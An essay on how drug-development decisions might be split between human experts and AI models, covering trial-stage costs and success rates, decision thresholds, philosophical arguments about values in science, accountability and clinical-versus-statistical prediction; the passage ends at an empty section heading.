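# Dividing decisions between human experts and algorithms in scientific research

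## Which research decisions are at issue, and what authority over them means

Scientific research requires people to decide which question to pursue, which experiment to run, which result to trust, and when to give up, all before they know the answer. Researchers have traditionally made these choices by judgment, alone or in committees. Statistical models and artificial intelligence (AI) now contribute to many of them. Some models rank hypotheses or forecast results, and in a few laboratories an algorithm picks the next experiment and a robot runs it. Any organization that does or funds research has to decide which of these choices to leave to its experts and which an algorithm may inform or make.

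Drug development is a good place to study the question because its decisions are expensive, companies record them, and clinical trials eventually test many of them. A Reuters report that KSL carried in October 2026 put the industry's spending on human trials at about $140 billion a year and the share of drug candidates that win approval at around 12%. It also cited a McKinsey estimate that investment in AI drug discovery reached $8.4 billion in 2025, more than double the 2023 figure. Most of that effort goes into designing molecules, and less goes into proving that a drug works in patients, which is slower and costs more.

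### One drug, decision by decision

Zasocitinib, a daily pill that the Japanese drugmaker Takeda is developing for several immune diseases, has been through most of the decisions in a drug project. The first is the choice of a disease and a target, the molecule in the body that the drug should act on. Zasocitinib's target is an enzyme called TYK2, which researchers found by analyzing human genetics, according to Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump. The heads of a research department usually make this choice on the advice of their biologists. It costs little to make, and little to reverse while the work stays in the laboratory, but a mistake may surface only years later. *Perspective on the challenges and opportunities of accelerating drug discovery* (Santa Maria, Wang and Camargo, 2023) describes the field as a chain of decisions that teams must often base on surrogate or partial readouts,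 which are measurements that stand in for the one they want.

Chemists on the project team next decide which molecules to make, test a batch, and revise. A poor choice wastes some material and time, but the following batch can correct it. Zasocitinib's developers used machine learning at this stage to "polish" the structure, as Plump put it.

The team nominates one compound as the clinical candidate, which then enters the safety studies required before any testing in people. A research committee usually approves or refuses the nomination. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this nonclinical stage costs $11.8 million on average and lasts 31 months. All the paper's costs are in 2018 dollars and based on data from 2000 to 2018. The nonclinical cost is the least certain of them because it was derived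 from a ratio in earlier work. If the candidate does poorly, the company can switch to a second compound, but must repeat much of the safety work.

People outside the company share the decision to give a drug to humans for the first time. In the United States the sponsor, the organization responsible for the trial, must file its plans with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. An ethics board must approve the protocol, and each volunteer must consent. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, generally in a small number of healthy volunteers, as the review *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* explains. Sertkaya and colleagues give an average cost of $7.1 million. The sponsor can halt the trial after any dose but cannot reverse a dose already given.

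Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, and at what dose, in patients with the disease. A development committee inside the company usually decides whether to start it. Phase 2 costs $21.0 million on average, with about 235 patients per trial. It is also the first serious test of the original choice of target. If the drug fails, the company can't recover the money or undo the patients' exposure, but it keeps what it learned and can try the drug in another disease. Takeda has zasocitinib at several of these stages at once, with phase 2 studies running in Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, a phase 3 trial in psoriatic arthritis, and an application for US approval in plaque psoriasis.

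Phase 3 is the expensive stage. Sertkaya and colleagues found that it costs $89.3 million on average, ranging from $31.3 million for genitourinary drugs to $214.4 million for pain and anesthesia, with about 630 patients per trial. Senior executives usually decide whether to start Phase 3, because a failure can hurt the whole company. When the Swiss firm Novartis announced in September 2026 that del-desiran, its drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, had missed its goal in a late-stage trial, its shares fell 11% and the company lost $30 billion in market value.

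The sponsor can stop a project at any of these stages, often on the advice of an independent committee that monitors the trial data, and the FDA can order a halt. Stopping costs little cash. A company can in principle reverse the decision, but this is hard in practice because the team disperses, the patent keeps running toward expiry, and patients move to other treatments. Wrong decisions to stop are also harder to detect. A project that wrongly goes ahead ends in a failed trial that everyone can see, whereas a good drug that a committee wrongly abandons may produce no further results. The record therefore provides much better evidence for judging "go" decisions than "no-go" decisions, which limits any comparison of human and machine judgment.

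The early choices involve more money than the cost of a single project suggests. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate the cost of developing a successful drug at $172.7 million, or $515.8 million including failures and $879.3 million including both failures and the cost of capital. The nonclinical stage makes up 6.8% of the first figure and 27.0% of the second, because companies pay for so many candidates that never reach the market. Time also matters. The interval between one trial and the next, when many of these decisions are made, grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

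### How many projects survive each phase

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) has the most detailed recent figures by phase. It covers 10,954 programs from 2014 to 2023, each pairing one drug with one disease. The last two columns below are calculated by multiplying its rates.

| Stage | Share that passed | Left from 1,000 entering phase 1 | Chance of approval on entering the stage |
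|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47.3% | 473 | 6.7% |
| Phase 2 | 28.0% | 132 | 14% |
| Phase 3 | 55.0% | 73 | 50% |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | 67 | 92% |

These rates partly reflect company choices as well as how often drugs work. Phase 1 success fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes the drop to companies now enrolling patients in phase 1, looking for early signs of efficacy, and dropping weak programs sooner. He also names lack of market potential as a leading reason for ending a program, so a drug can count as a failure in these statistics even if it does everything its chemists hoped.

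Anyone who uses a base rate, the share of comparable past projects that succeeded, also has to check what it counts. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, counted active ingredients rather than drug-disease pairs at 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022. On average, 14.3% of a company's ingredients won a first approval, ranging from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. If zasocitinib is approved for psoriasis but fails in Crohn's disease, their method counts one success, while Chancellor's counts one success and one failure. The two studies also cover different mixes of companies. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warned that the industry-curated databases usually used for such estimates may suffer from selection bias.

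Chancellor's data end in 2023, but little has probably changed since. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that industry-wide success rates in 2025 matched those of the year before. At small companies, however, programs with verified AI involvement passed phase 1 at a rate of 75% over the latest three years, well above comparable programs without it. In phase 2 they did no better than their peers, the cohort is small, and too few have reached the end of phase 3 to analyze. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that an AI-identified candidate from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS failed to get past an early trial. In most of the programs that Roland counts, AI helped to design the molecule, usually against a target that biologists already knew, but the figures don't show who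 decided to test the drug in people.

### Authority and influence

The phrase "the company decided" can cover several different rights. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) presents the 9A framework for how people and AI systems might organize joint research. It defines authority as permission to turn a contribution or recommendation into a consequential decision or action. This authority applies to particular actions, so one participant may have the right to propose but not the right to stop.

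In a phase 2 trial, the project team proposes a design, internal reviewers recommend for or against it, a committee approves the budget, and doctors and nurses at the trial hospitals carry out the protocol. The trial can begin only if the sponsor, the FDA, the ethics board and the patients all agree, but either the sponsor or the FDA can stop it once it is running. An organization could therefore give a model some of these powers without the others. For example, it could let a model halt a trial on a safety signal but not launch one.

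Influence is the effect that a person or model has on a decision without having the right to make it. Google's Co-Scientist, for example, is a system of AI agents that generates and ranks hypotheses. Zheng and colleagues describe a human scientist selecting which hypotheses go on to laboratory tests, so the scientist has the authority. But if the system produces hundreds of hypotheses and the scientist reads only the top ten, the ranking has already excluded most of them from consideration.

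Human approval can also become a formality, especially under automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Zheng and colleagues argue that approval is meaningful only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. Otherwise, the person may take the blame for a result that he or she could not control. Attaching an explanation or a confidence score to the recommendation has not reliably improved the joint performance of people and machines. The framework is conceptual, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested its proposed relationships in real scientific settings. Still, it shows that "a human makes the final decision" can describe very different arrangements.

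In drug development, models so far mostly influence decisions rather than make them. Alex Devereson, a McKinsey partner, told Reuters that companies are "dipping their toes" into AI trial modeling, for instance to assess a candidate before committing capital to it. Sometimes a forecast seems to have little influence. BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up that simulates trials, predicts that zasocitinib will fail in Takeda's two phase 2 studies. Plump responded in the KSL article that he has "immense confidence" in the drug's mechanism and doubts that AI is close to making definitive predictions.

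### Four questions for describing an arrangement

For every arrangement, it helps to ask who sets the objective, who picks the next experiment, who carries it out, and who judges whether the evidence supports the claim.

Each research decision can be assigned to a person or a machine independently of the others. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that act on physical experiments, treats the objective as an input from a person or institution. It then separates the decisions that a laboratory may delegate, including selecting an experiment, preparing the sample, interpreting the signal and confirming the result. For example, a scripted robot can prepare and measure samples while people choose the experiments and interpret the data, or an optimization program can choose the experiments while a person does all the bench work. A single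 scale of AI autonomy would obscure which decisions were delegated in each case.

In an ordinary phase 3 trial, the company sets the objective and picks the trial, and hospitals carry it out. The company and the regulator then both judge the evidence. Schuhmacher and colleagues note that a drug has to meet the company's own benchmarks for efficacy, safety and market, as well as the regulator's standards for approval. In AutoResearchClaw, a research system that Zheng and colleagues examine, AI agents carry the project from stage to stage, and a human researcher decides at designated checkpoints whether it proceeds. In the Virtual Lab, another of their cases, a human sets the objective and can redirect the work, while an AI agent acting as principal investigator directs the discussion among other agents.

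The last of the four questions is easy to neglect when a machine is fast at the other tasks. The developers of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making inorganic materials, initially reported that it had synthesized 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets. Scientists outside the project challenged both the identification of the products and their novelty. Zheng and colleagues recount that the developers clarified in a later correction that the compounds were new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. The outside challenges also prompted the developers to reanalyze the results manually. They confirmed 36 of the 40 syntheses they retained and found the other four inconclusive.

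### What goes into a go/no-go decision

A go/no-go decision is the choice, at a fixed point in development, to advance, change or stop a project. It combines a forecast of how likely the project is to succeed with valuations of how much success is worth and how bad the losses would be. In the del-desiran case, Novartis's chief executive had valued success by predicting peak sales of $5 billion a year, while BioinvestGPT had forecast in July that the clinical benefit would be insignificant. These predictions are compatible, since the drug might well have reached those sales had it worked.

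A small calculation shows how they combine. Suppose a stage costs C, which the funder pays whatever the result, and success is worth B. If the probability of success is p, the expected gain from advancing is pB − C. That is positive when

p > C/B.

The ratio C/B is the decision threshold. For a funder with C = $200 million and B = $1 billion, the threshold is 20%. A second funder, perhaps a charity that cares about a neglected disease, values the same success at $2 billion, so its threshold is 10%. If both receive a forecast of 15%, the first funder expects $150 million of value for $200 million of cost and should stop, while the second expects $300 million for the same cost and should go ahead.

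The two funders can agree on every scientific fact. A better model might move the 15% up or down, but it would not settle what success is worth. Nor does a company escape the valuation by writing a threshold into software, because somebody chose the threshold. (Philosophers of science make a related point under the name of inductive risk: how serious an error is depends on values.)

The model ignores later stages, and including them can reverse its answer. Suppose that the $1 billion and $2 billion are the values of an approved drug, and that a project that passes this stage still needs a $300 million trial with a 60% chance of success. For the first funder, passing is then worth 0.6 × $1 billion − $300 million = $300 million, and the threshold rises from 20% to 67%. For the second funder, passing is worth $900 million and the threshold is 22%. At a forecast of 15%, both should now stop,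 so their disagreement no longer affects the decision.

The condition also leaves out harm to patients and the value of learning. If H is the expected harm of running the trial and L is the value of what the funder learns from it whatever the result, both in money, the condition becomes p > (C + H − L)/B. In the one-stage example, if the trial would settle whether the target matters in humans, and knowing that is worth $60 million to the first funder's other projects, then L is $60 million. If H is zero, the threshold falls to 14%, and the funder should now run the trial on a forecast of 15%.

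Harm is harder to price, and many people would refuse to try. An ethics board treats serious risk as a limit that no expected profit can override. Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the trial simulation company QuantHealth, asked in the KSL article whether it is still ethical to put patients through a trial that will most likely fail. His company sells the simulations that would identify such trials, so he has an interest in the answer. His question is still fair, but a ban on trials that will probably fail would have blocked many drugs that turned out to work, since 28% of programs pass phase 2 and most therefore enter it more likely to fail than to succeed.

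There are four competing positions on who should have authority over decisions like these. One is that scientists should keep the final decision, because it involves values and someone must answer for the consequences. Another is that a model should decide wherever it predicts better than the experts do. A third is that models should act alone on low-stakes, reversible steps, while people approve the rest. The most far-reaching would let AI systems run whole research projects, from the hypothesis to the reported result.

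## The case for leaving the final decision to scientists

Many drug researchers who welcome AI still want a scientist to make the final decision. In January 2024, practitioners writing in the trade magazine The Medicine Maker argued that "a chemist should always have the final say" on which machine-generated compounds to pursue. In June 2026, Peter Tummino, head of research and development at the biotechnology company Nimbus Therapeutics, argued in MedCity News' *AI in Drug Discovery* that scientists should make a bigger decision, the choice of target, because it takes a kind of judgment that AI cannot yet supply. In an interview with The Scientist, *Integrating AI as a Human-Guided Tool in Translational Science*, he said that Nimbus does not currently use AI to make final decisions about targets.

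These people have an interest in scientists keeping the final say. Nimbus sponsored the interview, in which Tummino says its scientists' skill in applying AI sets the company apart. Chemists who ask for the final decision are asking to keep part of their own job. They may still be right, but both articles are opinion pieces, and neither compares scientists' choices with a model's.

The position rests on four arguments, which concern values, accountability, novelty and the weighing of incomplete evidence.

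### Values

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic version of the first argument. Others had already pointed out that scientists need values to choose a problem and that they have personal biases. Rudner thought these points too weak, because a critic can reply that choosing a problem comes before the science starts and that good scientists try to suppress their biases. He wanted to show that values enter scientific reasoning itself:

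1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.
5. Judging the seriousness of a mistake is an ethical judgment, so scientists make ethical judgments as scientists.

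Rudner would demand a very high probability before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but he would settle for less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Researchers make the same kind of choice when they pick a statistical significance level. Someone who tests at the 5% level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of announcing an effect when none exists, and no theorem shows that 5% is the right level.

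Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that acceptance depends on the stakes but concluded that scientists should therefore not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test on a sample. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a veterinarian wants to give it to a pet monkey. Let G be the benefit of using a clean batch, L the harm of using a contaminated one, and p the probability that the batch is clean. Using the vaccine makes sense when pG > (1 − p)L, which means

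p > L/(G + L).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the harm to the child would be 999 times the benefit, and the harm to the monkey 19 times. The doctor's threshold is then 99.9% and the veterinarian's is 95%. If the tests make it 99% probable that the batch is clean, the veterinarian should use it and the doctor should not. A scientist who simply accepts the hypothesis misleads the doctor, while rejecting it would mislead the veterinarian. Applying the strictest threshold to everyone would be wrong for those with less at stake.

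Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and so has judged the evidence for that number to be good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's argument among the strongest objections to his own view, and he admitted that the view does not look much like ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws, without a probability attached.

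The philosopher Heather Douglas agrees with Rudner. In a 2009 passage quoted in the paper *Inductive Risk*, she tells scientists to weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and to "set burdens of proof accordingly." She also limits how scientists may use values. For example, a toxicologist may demand more evidence of a compound's safety because patients could die, but may not treat the company's need for a product as a reason to conclude that the compound is safe.

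Her position also offers an answer to Jeffrey, since scientists make such judgments while estimating a probability, as well as afterward. Suppose a modeler has records of 100 comparable phase 2 programs, of which 28 passed, 60 failed for scientific reasons, and 12 ended because the company thought the market too small. The base rate is 28% if the modeler counts those 12 as failures, and 32% (28 out of 88) if the modeler leaves them out. With a decision threshold of 30%, this choice alone can determine whether a project goes ahead. The data don't settle it, because nobody knows how many of the 12 drugs would have worked. A modeler who worries most about futile trials has a reason to prefer the lower figure, while one who worries about losing good drugs has a reason to prefer the higher.

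Suppose a model supplies the probability and a committee sets the threshold. This is Jeffrey's division of labor, with the model in the scientist's place. The scientist's job, as he describes it, doesn't require a person, so his view gives scientists no special claim to the final decision. His view leaves that decision to the doctor, the veterinarian or the funder, who knows what is at stake.

On Rudner's view, setting the threshold is a value judgment, and so is deciding that the model is reliable enough for this use. He wanted scientists to make such judgments openly. He wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before detonating the first atomic bomb, and whether they had ever asked the question in that form. His objection to unstated judgments applies equally to an expert committee that votes without stating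 a threshold.

In Douglas's view, the people who build the model are also responsible. If a committee receives the figure "28%" but no explanation of what counts as failure, it unknowingly adopts the modeler's value judgment.

### Accountability

If a volunteer dies in a phase 1 trial, the family, the ethics board and the FDA will want to know why the sponsor thought the risk was acceptable. The head of clinical development can explain the reasoning, admit a mistake, lose their job or appear in court. A model can generate an explanation, but nobody can punish it or make it keep a promise. Funders may ask a similar but milder question about why a company spent their money on a phase 3 trial that failed.

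Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine's decision causes harm and it seems unfair to blame anyone. We normally hold people responsible for an outcome if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. When a trial committee follows a model's recommendation about a new compound, the committee may not know how the model arrived at it. The engineers who trained the model on thousands of old trials may not have known what it would recommend, and the firm that sold it may never have heard of the trial. If the decision causes harm, each of them has a partial excuse. Requiring a named person to make every decision is one way to close the gap.

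One difficulty with this solution is that the company already has a responsibility it cannot pass on to the model. It chose to rely on the model, could foresee that the model would sometimes be wrong, and as the sponsor remains responsible for the trial whatever advice it took. An executive can be held responsible for adopting a bad procedure as well as for making a bad decision.

The other difficulty is that a person's signature closes the gap only if the approval is meaningful in Zheng and colleagues' sense. A committee with 20 minutes per project and no access to the underlying data can't give that kind of approval, even if its members are excellent scientists.

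The practitioners in The Medicine Maker wrote that "we remain responsible" for supplying good data and for drawing conclusions rigorously. But scientists can meet both responsibilities without choosing each compound themselves.

### Novelty

The first drug against a new target can be worth far more than the tenth against a familiar one, but past projects are a poorer guide to whether it will work. In his MedCity News article, Tummino points out that a model trained on historical data has to extrapolate when it is applied to something new. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which does well on structures similar to those in its training data but considerably worse on others. He also argues that the setbacks that delay drug programs, such as unexpected toxicity, are too irregular for a model to learn from reliably.

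Some of this problem comes from giving the model the wrong objective. Suppose a drug against a familiar target has a 20% chance of success and would be worth $1 billion if it succeeded, while a drug against a new target has a 5% chance and would be worth $6 billion. A model that ranks projects by probability of success will put the familiar target first. A model that ranks them by expected value will put the new target first, because its expected value is $300 million, compared with $200 million for the familiar one. The company can fix this by changing the objective, which people need to choose, but it doesn't need people to pick each project.

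The 5% estimate is harder to correct. If the record contains nothing like the new project, the true figure might be 2% or 10%. The project would then be worth either $120 million, well below the familiar drug, or $600 million, far above it.

But this only shows that models are unreliable on novel projects. Leaving those projects to scientists is justified only if scientists are more reliable, and they have learned from much of the same past research. Tummino says that our understanding of Alzheimer's disease and pancreatic cancer is rudimentary and that a language model can't find answers in the literature if they aren't there, but the same is true of a committee of scientists. Scientists do have the advantage of being able to reason from a biological mechanism, as Takeda's do from the human genetics of TYK2. However, a convincing mechanism is weak evidence by itself, because most programs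 that enter phase 2 don't get through it, and presumably most of their teams also found the mechanism convincing.

Tummino recommends that companies test a model on genuinely novel cases before relying on it. That is good advice, and companies should test their experts' forecasts the same way.

### Weighing incomplete evidence

A team choosing a target might have a genetic link to the disease, a mouse experiment, tissue samples from a few patients, and news of a competitor's failed trial, but nothing on long-term safety. This evidence has no common unit, and some of it may conflict. Tummino argues that a good team assesses each aspect of the target despite the gaps, then decides how much weight each deserves. He says AI can't currently do this, but might if someone compiled a dataset of past target decisions and the reasons for them.

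Animal tests show how heavily the weighing of evidence can depend on detail. The letter *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry consortium's comparison of toxicity in animals and humans. A toxic finding in animals correctly predicted one in humans 43% of the time, while a clean result in animals was correct 86% of the time. Several of the letter's writers belong to groups that campaign against animal experiments, so they have a reason to stress the weaker figure, but they report both. An experienced toxicologist may know from practice that the two results deserve different amounts of trust, but once someone has calculated the percentages, a computer program can use them too.

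People can also write down at least part of the weighing as a rule. *Clinically Anchored GPCR Drug Discovery* proposes one for drugs that act on G-protein-coupled receptors, a large family of proteins on the surface of cells. Assessors score a program 0, 1 or 2 on each of five axes, with weights of 25%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 15%, so that full marks add up to 100. A program advances with a total of at least 75, gets a conditional decision at 60 to 74, and is stopped for rework below that. A zero on certain axes stops the program whatever its total, so strong evidence elsewhere cannot make up for a fatal weakness. For example, a program that scores 0 on the third axis and 2 on all the others has a total of 80, which is enough to advance, but the rule stops it because of the zero.

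People still have to choose the weights and score the evidence, and a rule with five axes may have no place for an unexpected fact, such as a report that a competitor's patients developed an odd rash. But anyone who believes that only a scientist can weigh the evidence needs to show that scientists do it better than a rule like this one, or than a model with the same evidence.

Developers of AI research systems sometimes assume that a human should make the final decisions, without testing whether this helps. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that carries out empirical studies in economics. A human researcher picks the question from a list the agents generate, and later decides whether the finished paper is good enough to publish. Zhu and Wang found that 69 of 79 proposed questions were feasible when the agents had first examined the dataset, compared with 34 of 82 when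 they hadn't. They also measured how many runs finished, how revisions went, and what the runs cost. They didn't compare the questions the researcher picked with those the system would have picked, so the study can't show whether the human choices improved the research.

### AstraZeneca's 5R reform

AstraZeneca's recent history is some evidence that scientists can get better at these decisions. Between 2005 and 2010, the company's research was less productive than the industry average. According to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018), AstraZeneca brought more compounds than average into late-stage development, but more of them failed. The main reasons were poor safety, weak evidence for the target, too little proof that the drug acted on it, and a poor choice of patients.

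In 2011 the company reorganized its decisions around five criteria, the "5Rs." They ask whether a project has:

- the right target, with good evidence that it matters in the disease;
- the right tissue, meaning that enough of the drug reaches the place where it has to work;
- the right safety;
- the right patients, the ones most likely to benefit;
- the right commercial potential.

AstraZeneca also tried to build a culture of "truth seeking," in which decisions would be more rigorous and quantitative. In 2018 its researchers reported that the share of nominated clinical candidates that succeeded through the end of phase 3 had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

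That is a large improvement, but a before-and-after comparison can't show what caused it. Filipova and colleagues point out that the company changed many things at once, including how it validated targets, modeled doses, selected patients and assessed safety. Better laboratory methods may have contributed as much as better judgment. The company also started from an unusually bad period, so some recovery was likely even if the reforms had no effect.

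Wong and colleagues found that the success rate for all drug development programs across the industry fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013 and then began to recover. That pattern can't easily explain a nearly fivefold rise at one company, but it means that AstraZeneca's two numbers alone don't measure the size of the reform's effect. A compound also usually takes many years to get from nomination to the end of phase 3, so many of the late-stage successes in 2012–2016 probably came from compounds that AstraZeneca had nominated before the reform.

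A company can also raise its success rate without finding more drugs. Suppose it used to nominate 100 candidates, of which 4 succeeded, and now nominates 16, of which 3 succeed. Its success rate has risen from 4% to 19%, and it has saved a great deal of money, but it has lost one good drug. BioCentury raised a related concern, that AstraZeneca's figures covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and considered novel biology a better test. The best evidence for improved human judgment therefore comes from familiar targets and drug types, where, according to the novelty argument, scientists have the least advantage over models.

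According to Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Target discovery at AstraZeneca*, lack of efficacy also remained a root cause of failure after the reform, which led AstraZeneca to work on how it discovers targets. Decisions about targets are the ones Tummino most wants to reserve for scientists.

The 5R results make it plausible that a committee with explicit criteria decides better than one without them. But AstraZeneca compared its scientists only with their own past record, so the results don't show that such a committee decides better than a model. The reform also made decisions more quantitative, so its results are poor evidence for unaided expert intuition.

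### Setting the rules or making each decision

A company could write down its thresholds, the harms it refuses to risk, and the kinds of project on which it trusts its model, then let the model's output trigger the decision within those limits. Would a scientist contribute anything that this arrangement lacks?

Routine cases require few new value judgments, because people made the necessary ones when they wrote the model's rules. Problems arise when a case involves something the rules didn't anticipate. An epidemic might suddenly make a mediocre antiviral far more valuable, or a trial might reveal a side effect that strikes only pregnant women. Someone then has to revise the rules, and needs the authority to suspend the model in the meantime.

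The case for having a human make the decision, and not just set limits on it, is clearest when the decision puts people at risk, because someone should be accountable for it. Nobody owes the public an explanation of why a laboratory made compound 212 instead of compound 213, and a department head can answer for the program that chose it. But a volunteer about to take the first human dose of a drug is owed a decision by someone who has examined the evidence on that drug, judged the risk acceptable, and can explain why. A general rule that the company wrote two years earlier doesn't meet that obligation.

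The arguments from novelty and incomplete evidence justify human decisions only in areas where scientists choose better than the available models, and those areas may shrink as the models improve. If a model did better on novel targets, both arguments would favor letting the model decide.

The claim that a chemist should always have the final say on which compounds to make is too strong. The choice exposes no patient to a drug, the next batch can correct a mistake, and managers can set the objective in advance. The remaining argument is that chemists pick better compounds than models do, and a laboratory can test that by making and measuring the compounds each picks.

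## The case for letting models decide where they predict better

Psychologists began running tests of this kind decades ago, though they tested forecasts about patients and students rather than choices of compounds. In most of their comparisons, a simple formula predicted at least as well as the experts. People who would give models the final decision cite this record. They argue that if a model forecasts better than a committee, a committee free to ignore it will on average make worse decisions, and the mistakes will hurt patients and funders.

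People still make the value judgments by setting the decision threshold, as in Jeffrey's division of labor, but they don't vote on individual projects. A project advances if the model's probability is above the threshold.

### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical models. The outcomes ranged from academic success to violent behavior. The models used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every case, as Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

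In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 such studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the remaining 65 showed no difference. Clinicians rarely beat the formula, but in nearly half the studies it only matched them. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a preface in which Meehl wrote that the later studies had come out "overwhelmingly" his way, a stronger claim than these counts support. Grove's team also left out nonhuman outcomes such as the weather and horse races, so their result is at best indirect evidence about forecasting drug trials.

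Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl explained the pattern in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). A formula always gives the same answer for the same data, while a person's answer can change with fatigue, recent experience or the order in which the facts arrive. A properly built formula also weights each fact by how well that fact has predicted the outcome in the past.

In 1970, Lewis Goldberg reported an experiment that shows how much inconsistency can matter. He asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. Other people had independently diagnosed the 861 patients. Goldberg then fitted a regression to each clinician's judgments, not to the correct diagnoses, to estimate the weight that the clinician gave to each scale. On new cases, the resulting formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician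 whose judgments it was based on.

A simple calculation helps explain this. Suppose a clinician's average weights would produce judgments that correlate 0.40 with the truth, but random variation from case to case doubles the variance of the judgments. The correlation then falls to 0.40/√2, or about 0.28. The formula keeps the weights but removes the random variation, along with any real insight that doesn't fit the weights. The clinicians in Goldberg's study must therefore have lost more through inconsistency than they gained through such insight.

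Formulas also use base rates, which Meehl thought clinicians consistently neglected. About 28% of drug programs pass phase 2. Suppose a biomarker result is encouraging for 60% of the programs that will pass and 30% of those that will fail. Among 1,000 programs, 168 of the 280 that will pass have the encouraging result, as do 216 of the 720 that will fail. A program with that result therefore has a 44% chance of passing (168 out of 384). A team that considered only the biomarker, and so treated success and failure as equally likely at the start, would put the chance at 67%.

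### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. A formula predicts that a certain professor will probably go to the movies tonight, but someone who knows him has just heard that he broke his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but this one means he will almost certainly stay home. A comparable case in a drug project might be the discovery that a laboratory mislabeled the samples behind the project's best result. A project leader's feeling that the mechanism is special is too common to justify an exception. Allowing exceptions is only useful if experts can tell these cases apart, and experiments on overriding algorithms test whether they can.

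Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition is excellent, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about experts but agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

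Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test was positive, though they couldn't at first explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified the cues they used, several of which were not yet in the medical literature. By contrast, the experts in Philip Tetlock's study of long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Both kinds of expert may feel equally confident, so Kahneman and Klein advise judging an intuition by the environment and the expert's history of learning it rather than by confidence.

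The same person can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. A chemist who orders a new compound may learn within weeks whether it binds to its target. An executive who approves a phase 2 trial waits years for the result and may have changed jobs by then.

The executive also sees few results. Suppose a committee starts ten phase 2 programs a year and each takes three years to produce a result. After a decade, the committee has 70 results. If it chooses no better than average, about 28% of the programs will have passed, with a standard error of more than 5 percentage points. A committee skilled enough to raise the true rate to 35% could hardly tell its skill from luck, and its members would have just as much trouble working out which of their hunches had been right.

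Decisions to stop a project provide even less to learn from. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments where people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true. Similarly, when a committee stops a project, the project never becomes a drug, and the committee can take this as proof that it was right.

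By these standards, intuition about late-stage trials deserves little trust. A model may not deserve more, since the outcomes may be nearly unpredictable for people and models alike. Kahneman and Klein say algorithms clearly beat people in two situations: when the available cues are weak, so that consistency matters most, and when the environment is so predictable that people fail only through lapses of attention. Phase 2 looks more like the first situation, provided there are at least some weak cues.

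They also list what an algorithm needs: the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify its cost, and conditions that won't soon make it obsolete. In drug development, the benefits easily justify the cost, because avoiding one failed phase 3 trial saves tens of millions of dollars. The record is also far larger than any committee's experience, with more than 10,000 programs in Chancellor's data alone, although it contains few similar cases for a drug against a new target. Outcomes are harder to measure reliably, since companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons. Conditions also change, and a model fitted to phase 1 results from 2006–08 would have been much too optimistic by 2021–23.

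Kahneman and Klein want people to keep monitoring any algorithm that replaces human judgment, but they warn that supervisors tend to become passive once an algorithm makes the decisions. In their view, the supervisor's job is to watch the algorithm's performance and look for changes in the environment, which is different from approving each decision.

### Why companies keep weak projects alive

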